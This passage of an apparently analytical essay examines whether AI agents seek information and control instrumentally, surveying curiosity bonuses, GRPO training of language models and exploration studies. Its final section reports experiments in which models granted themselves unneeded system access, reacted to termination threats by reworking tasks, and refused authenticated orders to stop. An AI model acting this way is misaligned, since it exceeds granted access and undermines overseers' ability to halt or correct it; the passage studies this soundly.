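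The reply concedes only that information was useful to agents that lacked it and had time to use it, which is still less than Omohundro or Bostrom would want. An agent that has learned the whole chain gains nothing from further exploration, and if the reward at the far end were 0.1 while the reset action gave 0.2, exploring would only have reduced the agent's reward. But a capable agent in an unfamiliar place lacks information again, and in a world too big to learn completely, it may always lack some.

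The reply is more successful against the pursuit claim. In every one of these experiments, the engineer supplied the push towards information, as a reward, as noise or as a list of places to revisit. The results show that this push helped, but not that an agent given only its task would have developed it on its own.

### Control rewards don't fit the reply

All four bonuses that Taïga and colleagues compared on Atari games reward curiosity, so their results don't apply to control rewards. Matusch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between input entropy and information gain, but empowerment's correlations with them were only 0.66 and 0.55. Since empowerment doesn't fade, a designer who wanted only a temporary aid to exploration would have little reason to choose it.

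Klyubin and colleagues gave two reasons for proposing empowerment in *Empowerment*. Only one of them, the hope of speeding up evolution, resembles the reply. The other was that control could serve as a universal utility function, and they summed up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge and colleagues, in their own *Empowerment*, illustrate this reason with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without it. These people already know what corkscrews do. Their preference substitutes for long-range planning, and it remains useful after the learning is over.

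The 2005 experiments don't support the idea of a learning aid either, because they had no task and so couldn't show whether control makes anything else easier to learn. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre, and scored each sensor by the agent's empowerment over four steps, minus a tiny penalty for complexity. The evolved sensors suited their locations. At the source, the best sensor could tell 20 situations apart (4.32 bits), the most the experiment allowed. Far from the source, the best sensor could tell only seven apart (2.81 bits).

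Even the argument about evolution doesn't imply that the bonus would fade. An animal dies only once, so survival never becomes a frequent reward that could replace a preference for control. If that preference evolved because it sped up evolution's search, each animal would still have it for life. The same would hold for a machine whose task reward stayed sparse for as long as it ran, and its designer would have no obvious moment to switch the bonus off.

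## Training language models by reinforcement without curiosity bonuses

Language models are the most capable learned agents, and developers train them by reinforcement on problems where reward is very sparse. If agents needed curiosity rewards to become capable, this training should include them, but the best-known published methods don't. The sample-efficiency reply predicts their absence, because a language model starts reinforcement learning with knowledge that a game-playing agent must gather itself. Researchers have nevertheless begun adding curiosity bonuses, with mixed results.

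### How a model learns from a group of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests.

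The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete. A solution may run to thousands of tokens, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

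Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes the procedure.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, sixteen in DeepSeek's case.
2. A program checks each answer $i$ and gives it a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage,

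$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

4. Training makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.
5. A cap on how far each token's probability can usefully move, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the changes small.

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and four of the sixteen answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

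| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The model learns most from a rare success or a rare failure, and it learns nothing when all the answers earn the same reward, which can happen when a problem is too easy or too hard. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a small pretrained model had to get an agent out of a room. The games in its pretraining data allowed twenty steps, enough for every attempt to succeed, so the experimenters cut the limit to between four and seven.

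The GRPO formula has no term that rewards novelty. Exploration comes mainly from randomness in how the model picks tokens, which developers can adjust with a setting called temperature.

### What the published recipes reward

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from its pretrained model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

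Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with more reward terms. One rewarded keeping to a single language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This term slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the answers easier to read. For general requests, DeepSeek used separate models to score helpfulness and safety.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a variant of GRPO with the same name and includes the code and data. The variant gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a penalty for answers that run too long. Using −1 instead of 0 makes no difference to the advantages in the table, because the formula rescales the rewards. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent that uses tools, first on worked examples and then with GRPO, using a reward for the quality of the result.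 A language model scores each result and passes uncertain cases to a second model.

The survey by Yang and colleagues lists the extra terms that designers commonly add for length, format, style, readability and step-by-step progress. It treats curiosity rewards separately, as one of several research approaches to exploration.

One recipe includes something like an exploration bonus. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), which trains a model for autonomous driving, gives a small reward for a wrong answer if the model made at least one valid call to a software tool. Its designers explain that rewarding only correct answers teaches the model nothing on questions it can't yet answer, which are the ones the tools are meant to help with. A wrong answer with a tool call earns more than a correct answer without one, but a correct answer with a tool call earns more than twice as much. The bonus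 is for one specific useful action, like the box-opening reward that Singh's group found by search.

Published recipes may leave out important details. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key parts of their methods. When the team first ran ordinary GRPO on a model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. The published recipes show that large gains are possible without curiosity bonuses, but OpenAI and other companies could still be using them without saying so.

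### Why random sampling is often enough

Random sampling works if the model already succeeds often enough for training to reinforce its successes. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that a model with a success rate of $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The table shows what a run of that size would produce at a constant success rate.

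| Success rate | Average attempts per success | Groups of 16 with a correct answer | Correct answers in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 81% | about 532,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6% | about 5,300 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 0.0000016% | about 0.005 |

If one in ten of the model's answers were correct, the first training step would give it about 51 correct answers to learn from. The run would have to be nearly 190 times as long before we could expect one correct answer if the rate were one in a billion.

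A fairly small difference in reliability can separate these cases. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97.7% of the time will solve the problem about once in ten attempts, while one that gets each step right 81.3% of the time will solve it about once in a billion.

Without pretraining, a model would be far less likely to produce a correct answer. Some models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and if such a model chose tokens with equal probability, it would write a particular twenty-token answer about once in $10^{102}$ attempts. DeepSeek's pretrained model scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning. A question with that success rate yields at least one correct answer in 93% of groups of sixteen attempts.

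Pretraining replaces much of the exploration that a curiosity bonus would otherwise encourage. People had already explored mathematics and written down what they found, and the model learned from their writing. Similarly, in Sorg's five-state chain, agents that knew more at the start gained less from a bonus.

Yang and colleagues point out that when a language model answers a maths question, the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token. Unlike an agent in a chain of states, the model doesn't have to discover where its actions lead, although it still has to find out which lines of reasoning work. The lack of curiosity bonuses in this training is therefore weak evidence about agents in unfamiliar environments, which also have to learn what their actions do.

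### How training makes answers more alike

GRPO relies on variety among the model's answers, but it can reduce that variety. The DAPO team found that the entropy of the model's choices fell quickly in early runs, until some groups consisted of nearly identical answers. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Identical answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of them.

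Part of the cause is how GRPO distributes credit. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) shows that a method's total credit is proportional to how often it appears in the group. Suppose a group of sixteen answers has four correct ones, three using algebra and one using geometry. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, so algebra gets 5.20 in total and geometry gets 1.73, although both methods work. The next group will probably contain even more algebra. If the model uses geometry in 2% of its answers, 72% of groups of sixteen won't include it.

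The cap on probability changes makes this worse. With the usual cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower limit unchanged, which let unlikely tokens grow more.

This change raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%. Discarding groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, and sampling more questions until the batch was full, raised it more, from 42% to 50%. Neither change rewards the model for novelty, and the second discards the hardest questions, where the model most needs to discover something.

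Some researchers instead add a reward for entropy itself. This resembles rewarding an agent for watching a noisy television, because it encourages randomness whether or not it is useful. Jin and colleagues separate the entropy of a model's answers into three parts: uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, variety among correct answers, and variety among wrong ones. Their example is two models that are each right half the time.

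| | Two correct methods | Two wrong methods | Correct methods found in 16 tries, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 49% and 1% | 25% and 25% | 1.15 |
| Second model | 25% and 25% | 49% and 1% | 1.98 |

The two models have the same entropy, but the second is much more likely to find both correct methods. In the experiments, training with an entropy bonus kept entropy high, but the model solved relatively few maths problems in repeated attempts. Results elsewhere are mixed. Yang and colleagues report strong performance both with and without such bonuses.

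Jin and colleagues propose adjusting the credit instead. Correct answers can earn more, and wrong answers can lose less, if the model was unlikely to write them, but a correct answer never earns a negative advantage. Three models trained this way solved more problems in repeated attempts than when trained with GRPO, with or without an entropy bonus, both in mathematics and on other kinds of question.

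Another approach changes the task reward so that variety helps to earn it. Developers often let a model try a question several times and measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train models directly on this measure. A correct answer then counts only if all the other attempts are wrong. With sixteen attempts and a 10% success rate, there is a 21% chance that the other fifteen are all wrong. With a 50% success rate, the chance is about 1 in 33,000, so the model gains almost nothing by becoming more reliable on that question. Their method, which has no bonus for novelty, outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method on maths problems. This is a better model of an instrumental goal than a curiosity bonus, because variety is rewarded only when it leads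 to a correct answer.

### Attempts to restore curiosity bonuses

Applying the older curiosity rewards to language models requires a way to tell when an answer is new. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried converting each answer into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, sorting the lists into cells, and counting the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts couldn't distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

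They then used the model's own surprise as the bonus. For an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens to a question $q$,

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to each token. If that probability was always 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and if it was always 0.5, the bonus is 0.69. A model could earn this reward by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction of the task reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with several schedules for the size of the bonus and averaged its scores on four maths tests.

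| Bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Fading steadily | 48.7% |
| Fading along a smooth curve | 49.7% |
| Strong at first, then abruptly removed | 50.6% |

The bonus helped only when it was temporary, which strongly supports the view that it aids learning. The size of the benefit is less certain, because two of the four tests were AIME papers with only 30 questions each.

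Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus based on disagreement. They trained several estimators to predict an answer's reward and gave the model a bonus for text on which the estimators disagreed. With two estimators, the average score barely changed, from 46.5% to 46.6%, but with sixteen it reached 48.6%. The disagreement shrank during training and was larger on kinds of question that the model hadn't trained on, as we would expect from a measure of unfamiliarity. The researchers proved that, in a simplified setting, the disagreement estimates the same quantity as a count bonus.

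Hu and colleagues reward an answer for novelty only when it is correct. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's similarity to the most similar earlier answer to the same question. They add it after calculating the advantages, because otherwise the GRPO formula would rescale it along with the task reward. For example, if all sixteen answers were correct and half received an extra 0.01 for novelty, GRPO would give those eight an advantage of 1 and the others −1, as if the others had been wrong.

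For questions that the model always gets wrong, Hu and colleagues use an idea similar to Go-Explore's. They save a promising beginning from a failed answer and have the model continue from there. They judge a beginning by how confident the model was while writing it. If an average beginning leads to a correct answer once in 100 attempts and the chosen one once in 10, the expected number of attempts needed falls from 100 to 10.

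On six maths tests, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, averaged 47.1% on pass@1 and 66.4% on pass@16 when trained with GRPO. With the novelty bonus and the saved beginnings together, it averaged 52.0% and 73.2%. Most of the gain came from the novelty bonus, which alone added 4.0 and 4.2 points. Saved beginnings alone raised pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points. On a second model, the two together added only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

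Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) introduce IMAX, the bonus closest to a control reward, in *How You Begin is How You Reason*. They leave the language model unchanged and train a set of prefixes, short lists of numbers placed before the question, which steer the model towards different styles of reasoning. One prefix starts from an instruction to write down equations, and another from an instruction to split the problem into cases. A prefix earns a reward for correct answers, and more if a classifier can tell from the finished answer which prefix produced it. This bonus estimates the mutual information between the choice of prefix and the answer, so it resembles empowerment with prefixes in place of actions. With two prefixes chosen equally often, the maximum mutual information is 1 bit.

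On the MATH-500 test, the bonus raised the pass@4 of Qwen3-4B with trained prefixes from 57.6% to 69.2%. Ordinary GRPO, which changed the whole model and had no bonus, also reached 69.2%. Its average score for a single attempt was 59.8%, compared with 50.5% for IMAX, though IMAX needed much less computing power. With GRPO as the training method, IMAX lowered the average score per attempt from 13.3% to 11.9% on a test of university-level problems and from 31.9% to 30.6% on a test of following instructions. The bonus therefore helped make a method that needs less computing power competitive on some tests, but the model could reach the same pass@4 on MATH-500 without it.

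### A separate model that explores

Punjwani and Goldblum reported in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (October 2026) that a novelty bonus can harm the model that receives it. They added random network distillation to DAPO and calculated the bonus from the language model's internal activity. They gave the bonus only for correct answers, because giving it for every answer had made training unstable by rewarding new kinds of nonsense.

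They compared this with a method that uses two copies of the model. The first, the explorer, trains with the novelty bonus. A filter keeps only correct answers that finish within a set length and don't repeat themselves, and selects the shortest for each problem. The second copy, the student, learns to imitate up to 500 of these answers and then trains with ordinary DAPO, never receiving a reward for novelty. The table shows average pass@1 on five maths tests.

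| Further training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| DAPO for four times as many steps | 47.3% | 63.6% | 30.9% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 64.7% | 32.2% |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

The direct bonus slightly reduced the improvement in mathematics on all three models. It also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions modestly below where they had been before training. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that a reward for solving maths problems covers only a small part of what a model knows. The model could forget most of Wikipedia without losing any reward, so training can't detect or repair that damage. The student's scores on the general tests didn't fall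 in the same way.

They also tried a novelty bonus adapted from work by Jens Tuyls and colleagues, which measures how unusual an answer is in the model's internal representation:

$$r^i = \sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \Sigma = I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers representing the new answer, scaled to length 1, and the $\phi_i$ represent earlier correct answers. If all $n$ earlier answers had the same representation as the new one, the bonus would be $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, which is nearly the ordinary count bonus. An answer unrelated to any earlier one gets a bonus of 1. When the explorer received this bonus, the smallest student scored 48.1%, compared with 48.9% for random network distillation and 45.6% for ordinary DAPO.

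Some of the student's advantage over DAPO may come from training on short, correct solutions rather than from the explorer's search for novelty, because the two methods differ in both respects. But imitating filtered answers did not produce the advantage by itself. On the 2024 AIME, a student that skipped the final DAPO stage scored 49.8%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary DAPO and 52.8% for the full method.

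The harm from the direct bonus is hard to reconcile with the gains that Dai's and Hu's groups reported. Dai's group found a benefit only when they gradually reduced the bonus, while Punjwani and Goldblum kept theirs at full weight in the direct comparison. Hu's group added their bonus at a different point in the calculation. The studies also used different models, training lengths and measures of novelty. Yang and colleagues noted in June 2026 that nobody had compared the main curiosity methods for language models on a shared test.

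This division of labour is similar to Go-Explore's. In both cases, the search for novelty led to useful discoveries, and the final agent could benefit from them without ever being rewarded for novelty.

### Two readings of the missing bonus

The success of language models trained without curiosity bonuses is a problem for premise 2 of the argument from engineering, which says that engineers working on unrelated tasks keep arriving at such rewards. Some of the engineers who built the most capable learned agents left them out. But this barely weakens the usefulness claim, which already allows that an agent with enough information gains little from looking for more. Supporters and critics of that claim could both have predicted that a well-informed model would succeed without the bonus, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

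Researchers have returned to curiosity bonuses when sampling stalls, which gives the usefulness claim some support. Their results suggest that a model can run out of useful variety and then gain from looking for new solutions. But these bonuses shouldn't count as independent discoveries, because their designers openly adapted them from the work of Burda, Bellemare and others. Researchers have also tried rewarding confidence instead. Yang and colleagues describe INTUITOR, which trains a model entirely on its confidence in its own answers, and DACE, which rewards confidence on easy questions and penalises it on hard ones.

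The model may also have picked up curiosity from the pretraining text, before reinforcement learning began. People write down their doubts, check their work and try another approach when the first one fails, so a model that learns to predict their writing can learn these habits too. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer answers, verified more of its steps and explored alternative methods, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek didn't reward any of this directly, only correct answers in the right format.

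One explanation is that checking became more common purely because it led to correct answers, as an instrumental goal would. Another is that the model learned to check during pretraining and the task reward strengthened the habit, much as animals use the curiosity they evolved to find food. The two explanations are compatible, and DeepSeek's results don't distinguish between them. Researchers could test them by pretraining a model on text with the questioning and checking removed, then seeing whether it developed these habits when rewarded only for correct answers.

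## Information-seeking and control-seeking in agents given no such reward

A direct test of the pursuit claim has to give the agent no bonus for seeking information or control. Researchers have run many such experiments on information and a few on control.

### Exploring in training and exploring afterwards

Nearly every reinforcement learner explores during training because the designer adds randomness to its choices. A robot that wanders into every corridor for this reason isn't seeking information, and it stops wandering when the designer turns the randomness off. Suppose the designer trains the robot in hundreds of buildings, rewards it only for leaving them, and then puts it in a new building with the randomness off. If the robot first goes to read the floor plan by the lift, it has learned to seek information, which is the kind of behaviour the pursuit claim is about.

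In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent makes several attempts at each new problem and remembers the earlier ones, and training adjusts it to maximize its total reward over all of them. RL², which did better than a learned curiosity reward in Zheng and colleagues' small worlds, works this way. Amin and colleagues describe another early agent, which faced a bandit problem, a choice among several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. The payouts were linked, so trying one arm could give information about the others. The agent learned to make a single exploratory choice that earned no reward, and then only collected rewards.

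This kind of training often fails when exploring means giving up reward in the early attempts. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that the leading methods then settled into not exploring at all. Norman's solution was to train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, so the designer again supplies the incentive to seek information.

### An agent trained only to earn reward

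Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which agents explore without any incentive to do so. The environment must repeat itself, so that early discoveries stay useful. The agent must remember what it has discovered. Training must give early choices credit for the later rewards they make possible.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each available action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. In the main test, the agent chose among three arms, each of which gave a reward with a fixed probability. After every pull there was a 1 in $n$ chance that three new arms would replace the old ones, so each set lasted $n$ pulls on average.

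The table compares the agent with two standard methods. The ε-greedy method usually pulls the arm that looks best and occasionally a random one. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one rate from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. A score of 0 matches random choice, and a score of 1 matches an agent that always knows the best arm.

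| Average pulls per set of arms | ε-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 |

A planner would also gain more from exploring when the arms last longer, as in the earlier example with a safe option and an untried one. The agent also scored higher with more memory, getting 0.704 with 1,024 tokens, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or without memory. But they measured exploration mainly by total reward, which can't quite establish this. If new arms arrive after every pull, every strategy scores zero on average, including one that explores constantly. An agent that forgets its results will also score about zero, however much it explores. The two results therefore show that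 exploration no longer raised the agent's reward, but it would take a record of the agent's choices to show that it stopped exploring.

Rentschler and Roberts trained the model only on recordings of long sequences of random pulls, so they supplied all the exploration that training needed. In the tests, the agent chose its own actions. The experiment therefore clearly separates exploration in training from exploration in testing, but it doesn't show that an agent could have discovered this strategy through its own choices, the step at which the methods Norman studied failed.

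The third condition was not necessary for the bandit problem. When Rentschler and Roberts credited each pull only with its own reward, the agent did about as well as before. They suggest that it was doing something like Thompson sampling by accident. In repeated runs with the same arms but different random histories in its memory, the agent's choices varied a lot early on and much less later. While it had little evidence, irrelevant details of the history may have shifted its estimates towards one arm or another, much as a random draw would.

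If this explanation is right, that exploration wasn't an instrumental goal. Training didn't connect a pull with its later benefits, and the agent varied its choices in a useful way because its estimates were unstable. A high score on the bandit problem is therefore weaker evidence for the pursuit claim than it looks, since an agent can earn one without valuing information.

The researchers' other test is more informative. The agent had to cross a small frozen lake with holes in it, and it earned more for reaching the goal sooner. Each lake lasted 30 episodes on average. The agent scored 0.408 without credit for later episodes and 0.670 with it. This difference is the paper's best evidence that the agent learned to explore for the sake of later benefits. In one lake it spent 9.1% of its time in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on. Its exploration was still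 unreliable. In some runs the agent kept walking into walls and never found the goal, while in others it reached the goal early by chance and stopped looking for anything better.

### Accepting an early failure

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a language model that plays games and uses a simulated online shop. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at each task. An action gets credit for later rewards in the same attempt, plus 60% of the reward from the next attempt and 36% from the one after. After a failure, the model writes itself notes on what went wrong. The researchers compared LaMer with the best of four ordinary training methods, which used the same number of attempts but treated each as independent.

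| Task | Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 2 | Solved within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In Minesweeper and the online shop, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third. We would expect this from an agent that accepts a lower chance of immediate success to gain information. But it also gained nearly twelve points in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The whole board is visible from the start, so that gain probably came from learning from mistakes, which may also explain some of the gain in the other two tasks.

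The title's "induces" is also a little strong. Jiang and colleagues found that the model's attempts at the same problem varied most before any of this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning removed much of that variety, while LaMer preserved more of it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, obtained a similar improvement by training agents on the reward from the final attempt. Their agents explored better than the alternatives and also adapted to opponents they hadn't met in training.

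### The same model before and after training on reward

A language model might explore only because it learned to from human text during pretraining. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning helps show whether reinforcement learning also contributed, and two studies have made this comparison using bandit problems.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that pretrained models explored too little. In a bandit task with ten arms and 50 pulls, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model tried only 40% of the arms, and larger versions tried 65%. Training the small model on the payouts alone increased the share of arms it tried by 12%, after an initial fall. Adding a bonus of 1 each time it tried a new arm raised the share from about 50% to 70%.

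Imitation led these models to explore only to a limited extent. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest one to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's average payout and picks the arm with the highest total. The model identified the correct arm in 87% of cases, but then pulled it only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases, it pulled the best of the arms it had already tried, so being able to identify the correct arm was evidently not enough to make the model pull it.

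In the other study, *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training on reward had the opposite effect. The study used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a bandit task with five arms and 300 pulls.

| | Before training | After training on payouts | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per pull | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Pulls of the arm that looked best so far | 65.4% | 91.7% | 95.4% |
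| Pulls of the arm that really was best | 63.1% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Runs that never pulled the best arm after pull 150 | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The trained model explored less and earned more reward. In three of 64 runs it permanently abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model never did. Chen and colleagues worry that this training encourages short-sighted choices, although UCB abandoned the best arm just as often.

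The two results are easier to reconcile if reward training moves a model towards the amount of exploration that earns the most reward. Gemma2 initially explored too little and Qwen too much, and training shifted each in the direction that increased reward. The studies used different measures, so this explanation is tentative. It fits the planner's reason for exploring, which favours gathering information until gathering more would lower expected reward. It fits less well with a version of the pursuit claim on which more capable agents always seek more information.

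### Agents that learn to stop asking

Results are mixed for more realistic ways of gathering information, such as searching the web and questioning people. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions using live web search. The model was rewarded when the words of its answer matched a reference answer and penalized for using the wrong format, but it got no reward for searching. In one transcript, the trained model found the right answer with its first search, then searched further to verify it. Such checking can raise the average reward if first answers are sometimes wrong. But this evidence comes from reading transcripts, so it is hard to tell how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the human text the model had learned from.

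Other agents trained on their final answers have stopped gathering information. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a paper on training teams of language-model agents, reports an extreme case in which a searching agent skipped the search in 0.5% of runs at training step 300 and in every run at step 400. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8% over those hundred steps, and to 19.2% by step 500. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs that produced any final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, so the agent may have learned to skip a stage that often kept it from finishing. The agent stopped searching even though searching had been useful, so the pursuit claim failed in this case although the usefulness claim held.

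*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how such failures can develop. Suppose a model playing a doctor asks a patient which medicines they take, and the patient names one that explains the symptoms. If the model overlooks the reply and gives the wrong diagnosis, training discourages the good question as well as the wrong diagnosis. The model then asks fewer good questions, so it gets less practice at using the answers.

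To measure this, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient's reply with "Unknown". This cut the model's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning, and from 61.0% to 55.5% afterwards. Training made the model much better at diagnosis, but it lost only about half as much accuracy without the patients' answers. Its reward rose during training while its questions became no more informative. The methods that Norman studied may have had a similar problem, since an agent that can't yet use information gains nothing by giving something up to get it.

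In *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a model asks questions to identify a secret number between 1 and 100. GRPO gives every question in a game the same credit, so a wasted question in a successful game is rewarded as much as a decisive one. *ECHO* avoids this problem by rewarding individual questions. A question that rules out half of the remaining numbers earns 0.5, and one that rules out none earns nothing from this part of the reward. With the new reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved the game about as often as leading commercial models and asked fewer useless questions than one trained with GRPO.

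This is another curiosity bonus, so it can't support the pursuit claim, but it does show that training on success alone had not taught a useful way of gathering information. Other designers have added rewards for gathering information. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards drawing out information that the model didn't already have, not asking questions as such. *SpeakRL* (2025) does reward the quality of clarifying questions, and describes as uncertain whether rewarding outcomes alone would teach a model to ask them. According to *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), few researchers had checked whether outcome rewards teach agents to search well.

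These failures count against the idea that any agent will seek information if information helps. They are weaker evidence about very capable agents, because most of the models in these experiments were small, and Zou and colleagues attribute the problem partly to a lack of skill in using the answers.

### Access and resources beyond the task

The evidence that agents seek information without a bonus is much stronger than the evidence that they seek control. In the bandit and puzzle experiments, information clearly helped agents earn reward, and researchers could vary the training to see whether the agents' behaviour changed. To study control, researchers mostly put an already trained model in a realistic setting and observe whether it takes more than it needs.

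*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated how much language-model agents influenced what happened next in text games, on websites and with software tools. Agents with more influence tended to do better at their tasks. This is some evidence for the claim that control is useful, but an agent may gain influence as a by-product of doing its task well.

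Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for control-seeking directly by having seven commercial models administer a Linux computer, running 2,800 tasks in all. In one task, the model had to create an account for an auditor who may only read certain files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access to the machine would be taking power it didn't need. Another language model judged the transcripts, and people reviewed the cases it flagged.

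The reviewers confirmed 40 cases, or 1.4% of tasks. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Before correction, the average score for acquiring resources was 0.87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate. It often started the next task on its list before anyone asked it to, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to confusion. Power-seeking was more common on long tasks, at 8.7% for those of 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those of five or fewer.

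In some conditions, the experimenters warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The warning alone didn't increase power-seeking, which averaged 1% with it and 2% without it. But Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by going back to repair earlier tasks, and said it was doing so because of the threshold. Staying in operation seems to have become an instrumental goal here, although the experimenters themselves had tied survival to test results.

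Some models also refused an order to abandon their work, even though the order contained the correct security code. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Responses from both models expressed doubt that the order was genuine. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, so the low rates of power-seeking don't include them.

The low rates are reassuring about ordinary administrative work but are weak evidence about the pursuit claim. The experimenters chose tasks that the models could complete without extra access, so a model that sought control only as a means had little reason to take more. Newer models have also been released since. A closer equivalent of the bandit experiments would make extra access a disadvantage at first but useful in later tasks, and would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

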